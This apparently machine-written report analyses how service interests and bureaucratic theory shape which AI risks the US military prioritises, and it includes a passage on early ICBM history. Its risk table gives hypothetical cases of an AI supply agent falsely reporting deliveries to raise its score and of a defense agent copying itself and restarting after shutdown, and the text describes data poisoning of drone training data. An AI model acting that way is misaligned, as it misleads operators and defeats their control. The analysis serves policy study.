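# How organizational interests inside militaries shape which AI risks receive attention

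## How a military decides which risks to work on

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations, predict when equipment will break and help choose targets. Each use carries risks. Software may fail in fog, an enemy may tamper with it, or a system may do its task in a way nobody intended. No military can work on every risk at once, so people inside it have to decide which ones get staff and money first.

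A modern military consists of many organizations that compete for budgets, missions and standing. Graham Allison and other political scientists have long argued that this competition affects which weapons a country builds, and it may also affect which dangers of AI a military takes up. Neglect can have other causes, some of them legitimate. Engineers may not know how to measure a danger, elected leaders may have ruled on it, or commanders may have considered it and judged another danger worse. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where Congress and its auditors publish much of what they find.

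### Services, commands and the secretary's office

The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has more than 2.8 million servicemembers and civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The administration has also called it the Department of War since September 2025. Its services are the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. Each has its own budget, careers and traditions, and trains and equips people for a particular kind of fighting.

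Wars are run by the combatant commands, not the services. These commands are headquarters that take units from several services and direct them in operations. Seven cover regions, such as Europe or the Pacific, and four cover functions: strategic deterrence, special operations, transport and cyberspace. Orders pass from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the commander of a combatant command, bypassing the heads of the services. The service heads sit on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which advises the president but commands no combat forces. Civilians in the Office of the Secretary of Defense review everyone's plans and spending on the secretary's behalf, and Congress writes the laws and approves the funding.

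The officers who would use an AI system in a war and the officers who buy it work for different bosses. A commander in the Pacific who discovers a flaw in Navy-owned software can complain about it but cannot rewrite the Navy's contract.

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a twelfth command, devoted to autonomous warfare (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Two months later, the officials setting it up issued a memo with near-term deadlines, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

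### The division of missions at Key West

The U.S. military services have argued over missions for as long as they have shared a department. Navy witnesses opposed an early unification bill in 1946 because they feared losing the Navy's aircraft and the Marine Corps, according to an official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The next year, Congress put the Army, the Navy and a newly separate Air Force under one secretary, with safeguards for naval aviation and the Marine Corps. *A New Look at Roles and Missions*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that the Navy still objected to defining missions by land, sea and air because that threatened naval aviation.

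James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, gave the chiefs until March 8, 1948 to settle their differences. When they could not, he met them at Key West, Florida, from March 11 to 14. According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, he asked them, "Who will do what with what?"

Forrestal answered on April 21 with a paper, reprinted in Cole, Goldberg and colleagues' *The Department of Defense* (1978), that assigned primary functions to each service. The Army was responsible for sustained combat on land. The Navy was responsible for combat at sea, antisubmarine warfare, the protection of shipping, and any air operations a naval campaign needed. The Air Force was responsible for defending the country against air attack and for strategic air warfare, meaning the systematic destruction of an enemy's capacity to fight. The Marine Corps kept its landing forces, on the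 understanding that it would not become "a second land army".

Each service also had collateral functions, in which it helped another service. The chiefs let a service cite a collateral function in support of a request for forces, but ruled that the function "shall not be used as the basis for establishing additional force requirements". In an example from the conference notes, the Navy might be unable to justify a large aircraft carrier on naval grounds alone, but those grounds plus the carrier's contribution to strategic air warfare might be enough. A primary function therefore mattered a great deal to a service, because the service could base a budget request on it.

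In *Stimson Report 8*, Blechman judged the Key West Agreement a weak compromise that gave each service roughly what it wanted and built redundancy into American forces. One of the agreement's stated aims was "to prevent gaps in responsibility". AI makes such gaps harder to prevent, because the services still divide their work largely by land, sea, air and space, while the same faulty software can turn up in all of them. Several services may want responsibility for a bomber, but it is less clear that any would want responsibility for a flaw they all share.

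### From notice to authority

Suppose an engineer at the Pacific command learns that a contractor trained a drone's target-recognition software on pictures from unguarded public collections. An enemy could have planted doctored pictures there so that the software overlooks any truck with a certain mark on its roof, an attack called data poisoning. The offices and procedures that this hypothetical case would go through are real.

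The engineer first has to persuade a superior that there is something to report, and the superior can choose not to act, since nothing has gone wrong yet. Even after something goes wrong, people may not find out. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, argues that militaries rarely have full knowledge of what happened in an operation, that people face institutional pressure to call decisions correct, and that secrecy excludes the outsiders who catch many errors in civilian software. Disagreement over terms can also be an obstacle. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. People who disagree about that may well disagree about which rules cover the drone.

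If the report survives, an office has to take responsibility for the problem. The service that buys the drone might say that poisoned pictures are a matter for cyber specialists, who might reply that nobody has broken into a network. Both can decline in good faith, leaving no one responsible. This happens even with needs that officers widely recognize, such as having enough ammunition. Lawrence reported in *The military lacks an ‘overarching plan’ to improve munition stockpiles* (2026) that the US military has no overarching plan for its munitions stocks, partly because making one is nobody's job. The lack of a responsible office is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a service wants to avoid a problem.

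An office that takes responsibility for a risk will want it included in the requirement, the formal statement of what a system must be able to do, which guides the purchase. If the requirement doesn't mention tampered training data, the contractor has little reason to spend money on it. Until 2025, a council of the services' second-in-command officers approved requirements through a joint process called JCIDS. Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered JCIDS abolished that August, returning the decision to the services after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

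*Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a November 7 memo from the Office of the Secretary of War, describes the replacement. The council now ranks the main operational problems facing the forces each year, and a new board, led jointly by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, directs money toward the highest-ranked problems. The board can change or end a service's requirement, but only by exception. The service can therefore leave the engineer's finding out of the drone's requirement, and the council can leave it off the list. Inside Government Contracts (2025) gives contested logistics, missile defense and drone swarms as examples of problems for the list, and a weakness in the training data of many different programs would be an unusual addition.

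The reformers had reason to be impatient. *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, released on December 3, 2026, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reports that new weapons take an average of 12 years to reach the troops. The 2025 memo responds to such delays by forbidding new layers of review that may slow fielding and having the services look for low-value reviews to remove. Anyone who proposes an extra check for poisoned data has to show that it is worth the delay.

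A requirement also needs money. The old joint process often failed to match requirements with funding, and a critic in Breaking Defense (2025) wrote that it "divorced needs from resources". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), work on a given year's budget typically begins more than two years before the money is spent. Each service drafts a five-year plan, the secretary's program analysts review it, the comptroller goes over the first year, and the request then passes through the White House budget office to Congress. A service planner or any later reviewer can cut the engineer's budget line to pay for something else. The plans have to describe the risks of underfunding a program, so there may at least be a written record of the cut.

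An advocate most wants a program of record, a project with its own approved place in the multi-year budget, because such projects tend to survive. Officials can move money during the year, but they must notify Congress or get its prior approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)*. Budgeting this far ahead suits ships better than software. A danger that first appears in this year's AI models has to be addressed with a budget that officials drew up before those models existed.

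After the developer's own tests, the system goes through operational testing, in which ordinary users try it under realistic conditions. Testers mostly find what they look for, and if doctored pictures aren't in the requirement, they may not think to try any. A service can also choose a buying route with less outside scrutiny. Staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office warned auditors that services could use fast-track routes to avoid tests that the law requires, and in February 2026 the office oversaw just 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one such route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

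Even if a test shows drones flying past marked trucks, somebody needs the authority to hold up the program. The service's acquisition officials (those who manage its buying) can order a fix or press on. The secretary can overrule them, the new board can end the requirement, and Congress can withhold the money. Any of them may decide to go ahead, and sometimes they should, because troops may be better off with a flawed drone than with none. Hegseth openly made the general trade in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That is a civilian leader's judgment about which risk to run, which is different from a service quietly protecting a favorite program, although the two can look the same from outside.

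### Signs of attention

Motives are hard to see, so it is safer to start from what an organization visibly commits to a risk. Here, attention means money, staff, a written requirement, a test, a binding rule, or authority to stop a program. All of these except the binding rule are stages of the drone's journey. A binding rule can apply to many programs at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes one example, Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that sets requirements for reliability, safety, human oversight and operational testing in certain autonomous systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports on rules at an earlier stage, since a committee vote alone does not make them binding.

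Speeches and strategy documents are weaker signs of a military's priorities than staffing is. An official can praise both safety and speed without choosing between them, but staff posts take money that could be spent on something else. In 2022 the Pentagon published a responsible AI strategy, with plans to ensure that its systems were ethical and reliable. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing this work had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026.

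Some strategies threaten budgets, which makes them much closer to funding decisions than to statements of intent. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which Sullivan quotes, orders a review for "resourcing adjustment" of exercises that fail to make meaningful use of AI.

The six signs are also imperfect. The administration requested $58.5 billion for AI-related investments in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Congress may not appropriate that amount, and the total does not separate work on AI's dangers from the purchase of more AI. The AI Acceleration Strategy has classified annexes, so a danger that looks neglected may have a secret program. The amount of attention a risk gets also doesn't show whether it deserves more, because a small risk should get little.

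### The AI risks at issue

Nine risks come up repeatedly in arguments about military AI. The examples marked "hypothetical" are illustrations, and the others come from Sullivan.

| Risk | What it means | A military example |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary getting ahead | A rival fields better AI sooner | The Pentagon's AI strategy treats adoption as a "race" in which "speed wins" |
| Unreliable performance | The system makes mistakes, or nobody knows how many | Outsiders cannot determine how accurately Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems picked targets in Gaza |
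| Hacking and data poisoning | An enemy breaks into a system or corrupts the data it learns from | The drone that overlooks marked trucks (hypothetical) |
| Dependence on a supplier | Forces come to rely on a company that may change its terms or lose favor | US forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model in Iran less than a day after the Pentagon labeled the company a security risk |
| Over-trust by users | People accept a system's output without checking it | An analyst with a hundred suggested targets to review in a day approves each within seconds (hypothetical) |
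| Harm to civilians | Use of the system kills or injures people outside the fighting | AI tools helped Israel go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day |
| Unintended escalation | Automated actions push a crisis toward a war that neither side chose | Patrol drones of two navies each treat the other's evasive turn as an attack and open fire (hypothetical) |
| Misalignment | A system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend | A supply agent, scored on how fast it clears orders, marks undelivered ammunition as delivered (hypothetical) |
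| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably correct, restrain or stop a system | A network-defense agent copies itself to other machines and restarts after operators shut it down (hypothetical) |

These risks overlap. Poisoned data makes a system unreliable, and a badly misaligned system may be hard to stop. A system can also harm civilians while working as intended. Under the law of war, as Sullivan points out, expected civilian deaths are weighed strike by strike, so a tool that finds many more lawful targets can increase total civilian deaths even if every strike is lawful.

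Work on one risk can also worsen or relieve another. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which makes it less vulnerable to the failure of any one supplier but gives it four companies' models to test. The hardest trade-off is between the first risk in the table and most of the others, because testing takes time that a rival may use. The AI Acceleration Strategy, in a line that Sullivan quotes, tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". "Alignment" may have a looser meaning there than its technical one, and the ranking could be right if a rival is close to a decisive lead. But the ranking is general, so an official who wants to delay a particular system has to argue against it.

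## What theories of bureaucratic politics predict

Political scientists who study bureaucratic politics treat a government's decisions as the result of bargaining among officials and organizations with different interests. Most of them wanted to explain wars, crises and weapons, and the main texts are decades old, so applying their theories to AI takes some extrapolation. Some expect a service to neglect a danger because working on it would hurt the service's interests, while others expect neglect even when that work would hurt nobody's interests.

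### Routines and bargains

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), Allison objected to the habit of explaining foreign policy as if a country were one person choosing the best means to an end. He offered two alternatives, which he expanded into the book *Essence of Decision* (1971).

In Allison's organizational model, a government is a loose alliance of large organizations that mostly keep doing what they have been doing. Leaders can disturb these organizations but can't control them in detail. Each one handles a narrow set of problems, promotes people who are good at those problems, and receives information mainly about them. An Air Force officer of the 1960s trained as a flyer, worked among Air Force colleagues, read reports about enemy aircraft and rose by serving the Air Force's mission. Allison thought these influences made the service's constant search for new manned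 bombers predictable. He also listed eight things that the Air Force tried to avoid. Five concern its budget, personnel or territory, and only two concern its strength relative to an enemy. President Kennedy's first budget raised Air Force spending by about 4 percent, but the Air Force protested because its share of the defense budget had fallen.

Allison argued that organizations deal with uncertainty by preparing for a few standard scenarios and scoring themselves on that preparation, rather than by estimating how likely various future events are. The Air Force's Tactical Air Command, for example, designed planes and trained pilots to fight enemy aircraft, and changed little even though it was more likely to have to support ground troops in Vietnam. Organizations can therefore neglect a danger outside their standard scenarios no matter how likely it is, at least until a disaster makes the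 failure undeniable.

In the bargaining model, individual officials matter more. They hold different positions, want different things and have unequal influence, and the resulting policy may be one that none of them intended. Allison and Morton Halperin argued in 1972 that senior officials look after their organization's health, which depends on its influence, missions and capabilities, according to E-International Relations' *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*. In this model, a risk gets attention if someone with enough influence gains by raising it.

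The bargaining model implies that the engineer who finds poisoned pictures in a drone's training data needs a powerful ally, while the organizational model implies that the engineer needs a new routine, such as a standard check that testers run on every data set.

### Core missions and service personalities

Officials value some of their missions more than others. Halperin used the word "essence" for the dominant group's view of what an organization's missions and capabilities should be. *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, which he wrote with two other former officials, Clapp and Kanter, gives numerous examples of the resulting maneuvering. Officials fight hard for functions that belong to the essence but are often indifferent to others, unless giving one up would let a rival into their area.

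A military service has a core mission, the task its officers regard as its reason to exist. For much of the US Air Force's history, that mission was manned flight. Officers easily see a danger to the core mission as a danger to the country. They see safety work outside that mission more as a chore that uses up money.

Carl Builder, an analyst at the research organization RAND, went further. According to the Hamiltonian Journal's summary, he argued that the Army, Navy and Air Force have "distinct and enduring personalities" that shape them more than political leaders or world events do. These personalities are close to what this report calls service identity, a service's shared beliefs about what it is for and which people and weapons matter most. One puzzle in Builder's *The Masks of War* is why the Navy was ready to fight aircraft over the Persian Gulf but was surprised by mines in the water.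 Both can sink ships, so the Navy was presumably better prepared for aircraft because its officers valued that kind of fighting more. In Builder's account, strategic thinking changes only after a disaster on the scale of Pearl Harbor.

A later RAND study examined how the services have competed since a 1986 law reorganized the Pentagon. According to Military Times' *Does this sound like your service?*, RAND's researchers have described the Air Force as valuing "technology above all else" and the Marine Corps as "institutionally paranoid". Such portraits are hard to test because an analyst who already knows what a service did can usually find a trait to match. Donnithorne, in *Culture Wars*, makes the idea more testable by asking whether a service's culture affects its willingness to carry out a particular civilian policy, which gives researchers an outcome to observe.

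### How services change

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen attributed the changes that services do make, despite their strong resistance, to civilian intervention. He argued that military organizations, left alone, stagnate and prefer offensive plans, which protect their independence. Civilians step in when a foreign threat grows, often with help from dissident officers. In the 1930s, for example, British civilian leaders pushed fighter defenses on a Royal Air Force that preferred bombers.

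The history of US Army doctrine partly supports Posen. Miller (2005), in *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation*, found that outside pressures explained much of the change in doctrine, particularly early in the Cold War. By the end of the Cold War, though, the Army was changing its doctrine partly to insulate itself from shifts in civilian policy. If Posen is right, civilians will correct some of the military's neglect of AI risks, but mainly where those risks could lose a war. A foreign threat serious enough to make a president take charge of military AI might increase attention to the rival's systems and reduce attention to misalignment in American ones.

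Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), doubted that civilians and dissidents achieve much in peacetime. He found that lasting change came from respected senior officers who created a promotion path for younger officers skilled in a new way of fighting, as happened with US naval aviators between the world wars. Such change can take a generation. His finding suggests that an AI risk will have few senior advocates if officers who specialize in it cannot become generals.

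Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at MIT, has defended rivalry between the services. An officer has good reason to point out the weaknesses of another service's weapon, and civilians who hear both sides learn things that neither would volunteer. His book on the Navy's Polaris missile describes a related benefit of duplication. The Navy had several teams work separately on a key component so that at least one would finish on time. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) puts this benefit into a formula. If each of *n* teams independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

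The same arithmetic applies to finding flaws. Suppose three services use the same AI model and each has a 30 percent chance of discovering a dangerous fault in it. If they search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 66 percent. But if all three run the same supplier's tests, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the combined chance may be little better than 30 percent.

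Michael Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that the more money and organizational change an innovation requires, the fewer militaries manage to adopt it. Horowitz also distinguishes technologies that sustain existing ways of working from disruptive ones. In War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (2019), Andrew Imbrie gives the automated sorting of surveillance footage as an example of a sustaining technology and autonomous battle management as an example of a disruptive one. Horowitz cites the Navy's decision not to turn its X-47B drone into a program of record as an example of bureaucratic politics blocking a potentially disruptive system.

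Safety measures are innovations too. Scanning software for known security holes fits the work of existing offices, but giving testers the authority to stop a program changes who answers to whom. By Horowitz's logic, that authority should spread much more slowly than scanning.

### Organizational frames

Unlike most of these theories, Lynn Eden's does not require anyone to have something to gain or lose. In her theory, an organizational frame is the perspective that determines "what counts as problems, how problems are represented, the strategies to be used" on them, and the limits on acceptable solutions (quoted in Hughes 2006, *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*). Eden developed the concept to explain why US nuclear planners predicted damage from blast but not from fire.

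Eden's frames shape what people decide to study. Psychologists use "framing" for a later effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether they hear a chance of survival or the matching chance of death. *Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006) traces frames to an organization's history and goals, which lead it to recruit people with particular skills. Those people build knowledge about the problems they know how to solve, and that knowledge settles into routines. Eden also describes a briefing on the US nuclear war plan at which someone asked how many people the plan would kill. The briefer answered that they were talking about "counter-military operations" and went on. He may not have been hiding anything, since the briefing had no place for the question.

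Self-interest and frames leave different evidence. If an official plays down a known risk out of self-interest, a researcher might find withheld test results or worried memos. People inside a frame may never have thought of the risk as their problem, so they would have nothing to withhold. Hughes suspected that planners had avoided the subject of mass fire because it horrified them or because they feared the public's reaction. Eden had considered both explanations and found no particular sensitivity about fire and no fear of disclosure.

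The remedies also differ. New money can tempt a self-interested office to take up a risk, but people inside a frame may spend it on the problems they already know. They are more likely to need colleagues from another profession. Bendor and Hammond mention the environmental analysts who joined the Army Corps of Engineers, whose questions about water projects were standard in their own field but unfamiliar to the engineers. In a hypothetical AI case, testers who have spent their careers measuring missile accuracy may pass a supply agent that gets a perfect score. A specialist in misalignment would ask whether the agent had cheated.

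Budget interests and sincere beliefs often mix. A service that has long prospered from a mission will hire people who see problems in terms of that mission, and their sincere views will then support its budget. Hughes preferred the broader idea of organizational momentum, in which invested capital, skills and routines together make a large organization hard to redirect. This may better describe most real cases, but it makes it harder to tell whether to change an office's incentives or its staff.

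### Five predictions about AI risks

The five predictions below are inferences from these theories, whose authors did not list neglected AI risks themselves. Someone else could reasonably infer a somewhat different set.

Theories of bureaucratic politics predict that officials will amplify risks that threaten their service's core mission or help justify its requests for money. An adversary getting ahead in AI is the obvious example, since a service that wants autonomous aircraft can cite a rival's autonomous aircraft as a reason to buy them. The Navy would worry most about a rival's drones at sea, and the Air Force about its pilotless fighters. These worries may be well founded, so a service's attention to a risk is poor evidence on its own that the service is exaggerating. But the theories predict that services will rate the danger higher than equally informed analysts who have no budget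 at stake.

Theories of bureaucratic politics predict that military officers will discount risks, such as unintended escalation, whose remedies reduce performance they value. A patrol drone that waits for human permission before firing back is less likely to start a war by mistake but more likely to be destroyed. Officers see the disadvantages of waiting in every exercise, whereas the accidental war may never happen. They should therefore welcome remedies such as better training and resist ones that slow the drone down. If engineers found a remedy that didn't slow it down, official concern about escalation should rise, even though the danger had not changed.

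Theories of bureaucratic politics predict that military offices will promote risks that bring them new money or roles. Cyberspace already has its own combatant command, and reports that an enemy could break into AI systems are a reason to enlarge it. Data poisoning can do as much damage as an intrusion, but it requires no break-in, so it fits the work of cyber offices less well. The theories imply that militaries will assign more staff to break-ins than to poisoning, by a wider margin than any difference in danger would justify.

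These theories predict that a military's attention to AI risks that fall on outsiders will depend on outside pressure. Civilians in a war zone have no say in a service's budget. Their deaths influence its decisions mainly through courts, journalists, allies and Congress, or through commanders who think that killing civilians loses wars. Attention to civilian harm from AI should therefore jump after a scandal and fade with the publicity. This is probably the least secure of the five predictions, because many officers regard the law of war as part of their profession and would object to a careless targeting system without outside pressure.

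Finally, the theories predict that militaries will neglect risks that no office is responsible for. Misalignment is the clearest case, because each service would rather let another pay for research that helps them all. Allison expected poor results from asking existing units to do work very different from their usual duties. A new office might not solve the problem either. Drezner argues in *Ideas, Bureaucratic Politics, and the Crafting of Foreign Policy* that offices founded to promote an idea tend to survive if they are insulated from the rest of the bureaucracy, but then have little influence on broad policy. Offices inside a larger agency have more chance to influence neighboring offices, but those offices also have more chance to suppress them.

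### Objections to the theories

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner (1972) argued that the bureaucratic politics view excuses leaders too easily. The president appoints the heads of the large departments, decides whose advice to hear, and directly affects their budgets. Officials also do not reliably follow the rule that "where you stand depends upon where you sit". During the Cuban missile crisis, the military urged the use of force, while the secretary of defense took a much more peaceful position. Krasner also saw a danger to democracy in this view, because voters cannot sensibly punish leaders for what a bureaucracy did.

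Krasner has a point about military AI. When Hegseth says he means to accept more acquisition risk, that is enough to explain why a test disappears, without a theory of service interests. But Krasner conceded that bureaucracies can settle matters the president isn't paying attention to. A president may well decide how fast to adopt AI, but will almost certainly not decide which doctored pictures to include in a drone's test. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Kohl, which found that bureaucratic politics flourished largely when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference. Even close attention doesn't guarantee obedience. Allison pointed to the Navy's rejection of the F-111B, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had pressed on it.

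Bendor and Hammond argue that Allison's models are too loose. They could not tell exactly what the models assume or what separates one from the other, and they found that many of the propositions do not follow from the assumptions. They called the bargaining model "an analytical kitchen sink" because it has so many variables, including officials' personalities. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein judged that the 1999 edition of Allison's book left some of the conceptual problems unresolved.

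One criticism of these theories that matters especially for AI is that people who share a goal may still disagree about facts, and are then likely to argue over evidence rather than bargain. Two officers who both want a reliable drone can disagree bitterly about whether a test shows that it is reliable. A dispute about an AI risk is therefore not, by itself, a sign of competing interests.

Bendor and Hammond also noted that the theory included almost nothing about hierarchy, even though it described politics inside one. They cited Warner Schilling's argument that reorganizing the armed forces would change which disputes reached the top, but would not end the disputes. For example, the Pentagon's 2025 reform returned responsibility for requirements to the services, which made it more likely that an argument over a drone's training data will end inside the service that wants the drone.

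The five predictions avoid some of this looseness because they depend on only a few facts about each risk: who would gain from work on it, who would pay for the remedy, who would suffer the harm, and whose job it is to address it. They don't assume that every official wants a bigger budget. *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, a handbook chapter, describes how later theorists replaced that assumption with motives that vary by type of agency.

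A more serious objection is that bureaucratic politics can explain any outcome after the fact. If the Navy funds AI safety work, researchers can say it is protecting its ships, and if it refuses, they can say it is protecting its shipbuilding budget. The theory's predictions can also conflict. A risk that no office owns should be neglected, but an ambitious office could also use it to claim new money. The only good defense is for researchers to commit to predictions in advance, working out each office's interests from promotions, budgets and past disputes before they look at how it treated the risk. They could reasonably resolve the conflict above by predicting that an office will claim an unowned risk only if the money is new and the work resembles what its staff already do.

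### When bureaucratic politics matters

Imbrie's 2019 article helps address Krasner's objection by naming four conditions that affect how much bureaucratic politics should matter. It should matter less in a crisis, when agencies tend to defer to the president. It should matter more while officials are formulating and implementing a policy than while leaders are setting the agenda or choosing among options. It should also matter more when career employees make the decisions than when political appointees do, and more in dividing scarce resources among competing purposes than in using force.

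In 2019, all four conditions suggested that bureaucracies would have a lot of influence over AI. There was no immediate crisis, governments had announced strategies that their agencies now had to carry out, and money was short. Most leaders knew little about AI, so Imbrie expected career experts to play a leading role in decisions such as which safety protocols to use.

Some of that has changed. Hegseth has taken a direct part in speeding up weapons purchases, and US forces have reportedly used an AI model in a war. Imbrie noted that the Pentagon's 2020 budget request included less than $1 billion for AI. That is a small fraction of the fiscal 2027 request, though the two totals may not cover the same things. More money could reduce the competition or attract more claimants. By Imbrie's conditions, service interests should now explain less about the general choice of speed over caution. They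 should still matter when a service decides what to write into a requirement and how many testers to hire. Imbrie offers the conditions as reasonable generalizations and does not test them.

### Rival explanations and contrary evidence

Technical uncertainty, civilian direction and sound strategic judgment could each produce the same neglect, but they should leave different evidence. If technical uncertainty is the cause, organizations with different interests, including companies and foreign militaries, should also neglect the risk, and attention should grow once somebody invents a good test. If civilians are directing the choice, there should be an order or a budget decision, and priorities should shift when the leaders change. If the neglect reflects sound judgment, there should be some record that officials compared the dangers, and people from rival services should rank them in roughly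 the same order.

The most informative comparisons hold these factors constant. A researcher could compare two risks that are about equally harmful and equally easy to measure, where only one brings an office money, or could compare how two services with different core missions treat the same risk. The findings below would count against the predictions.

| Prediction | AI risk | Contrary finding |
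|---|---|---|
| Services amplify risks to the core mission or ones that support a budget claim | An adversary getting ahead | Services rate rival AI no higher than analysts with no budget at stake |
| Services discount risks whose remedy costs prized performance | Unintended escalation | A service slows its own automated weapons without an order to do so |
| Risks that bring new money or roles find sponsors | Hacking and data poisoning | Cyber offices give poisoned training data as much staff as break-ins, with no new money or role for doing so |
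| Risks borne by outsiders need outside pressure | Harm to civilians | Services pay for tests of civilian harm before any scandal, lawsuit or demand from Congress |
| Risks that no office owns go neglected | Misalignment | Several services fund shared work on misalignment although none has responsibility for it |

A single contrary case would be weak evidence against the theory, since these are tendencies and a determined officer can sometimes overcome them, but a consistent pattern would be a serious problem for it. Suppose researchers could predict which AI risks get money and staff from how harmful and how measurable the risks are, and knowing who gains and who loses did not improve their predictions. The theory would then have failed for AI, even if particular services sometimes behaved selfishly.

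## Historical case studies of ballistic missiles, 1945 to 1962

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that carries a nuclear warhead about 5,000 miles. Its engines burn for only the first few minutes, then the warhead coasts above the atmosphere and falls on its target. The US Air Force began studying such a missile in 1946, dropped it in 1947, and did not make it a top priority until 1954.

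Two influential historians, Edmund Beard and Robert Perry, blamed the delay on officers' attachment to bombers. A later historian, Christopher Gainor, blamed heavy warheads and immature technology. Their dispute is a good test of theories of bureaucratic politics because many of the files are now open and the outcome is known. The same officers had to judge how far ahead the enemy was and how much danger to accept to catch up, as officials now do with AI.

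### The canceled rocket

According to *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic* (Gainor, 2011), the Army Air Forces gave the aircraft company Convair $1.4 million in 1946 to study two long-range missiles for a year. That December, budget cuts reduced the service's missile funding from $29 million to $13 million. By March 1947 its planners had canceled eleven of 28 missile programs, including one of Convair's two designs, a winged jet. Convair kept the other, a ballistic rocket called MX-774, but had to make one year's funding last for two.

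More cuts followed, and in May 1947 Major General Benjamin Chidlaw cancelled the rocket because it "does not promise any tangible results in the next 8 to 10 years". A staff report attached to his order gave two technical reasons. The rocket's alcohol fuel was too weak for the distance, and engineers knew very little about materials that could protect a warhead from the heat of reentering the atmosphere. Convair used its leftover money to launch three test rockets in 1948, but none came near the planned altitude of 100 miles.

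There are also signs that some Air Force leaders were attached to aircraft. A Convair official who lobbied for the rocket in Washington heard that some leaders thought "air vehicles without cockpits didn't belong in the Air Force". A priority list from June 1947 put missiles launched from bombers first and long-range missiles fourth out of five. But Brigadier General Thomas Power, who wrote the list, chose this order because he expected subsonic bombers to be the only means of long-range bombing for at least ten years. The Air & Space Forces Association's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005) points out that he was right.

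The service also kept two winged missiles, Snark and Navaho, which were meant to fly through the atmosphere like airplanes. Neither carried a pilot, so a simple preference for pilots cannot explain the choice.

### Weight and accuracy

Early atomic bombs weighed five tons and were effective within about half a mile, according to the Air & Space Forces Association. But a warhead that traveled 5,000 miles might land 75 miles from its target. In November 1947 the Air Force specified that half of its long-range missiles should land within 1,500 feet of the aiming point, which would have required them to become more than 260 times as accurate.

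Gainor notes that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie suspected, without evidence, that officers had based the 1,500-foot accuracy requirement on what bombers could achieve. The requirement was at least partly a choice, since the 1946 specification for MX-774 had allowed a miss of a mile. But a bomb that is effective within half a mile will often fail to destroy a target a mile away, so the stricter requirement may simply have been more realistic.

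The thermonuclear bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing hydrogen, strengthened the case for the missile. The first one, which the United States exploded on November 1, 1952, weighed 82 tons, but physicists were already working on lighter designs. In March 1953 John von Neumann and Edward Teller told the Air Force's science advisers that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could explode with the force of a million tons of TNT, about fifty times the power of the warhead then planned for the missile.

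A more powerful bomb can miss by more and still destroy its target. The radius of blast damage generally grows with the cube root of explosive power, so a bomb 50 times as powerful is effective within a radius about 3.7 times as large. A radius of half a mile would become about 1.8 miles. This rough estimate is close to the accuracy requirement that von Neumann's committee proposed in 1954.

A lighter bomb also needs a much smaller rocket, because most of a rocket's fuel goes to lifting the rest of its fuel. Neufeld (1990), an official Air Force history, reports that a 1951 study required Convair to plan for an 8,000-pound warhead. Convair thought the missile might have to be 160 feet long, with five or six engines. A missile carrying a 3,000-pound warhead would need to be only 75 feet long, with three engines.

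| Date of specification or proposal | Warhead weight | Permitted miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 5,000 pounds | 1 mile |
| 1951 | 8,000 pounds | 1,500 feet |
| December 1952 | 3,000 pounds | 1 mile |
| February 1954 | 1,500 pounds | 2 to 3 nautical miles |

Heat was a separate problem. In 1952 H. Julian Allen, a government aeronautical engineer, realized that a blunt nose would create a shock wave that carried much of the heat away. Designers had expected a sharp cone to pass easily through the air, but test cones absorbed the heat and melted.

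### Slow progress from 1951 to 1953

The Korean War ended the shortage of money. In December 1950 RAND reported that long-range ballistic missiles were feasible, and the next month the Air Force rehired Convair for the project that became the Atlas missile. But from 1951 to 1954 Atlas received $26.2 million, compared with $226 million for Snark and $248 million for Navaho, according to *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States* (Bair, 2003). Atlas's share was about 5 percent of the total for the three missiles, and most of it came in the last year.

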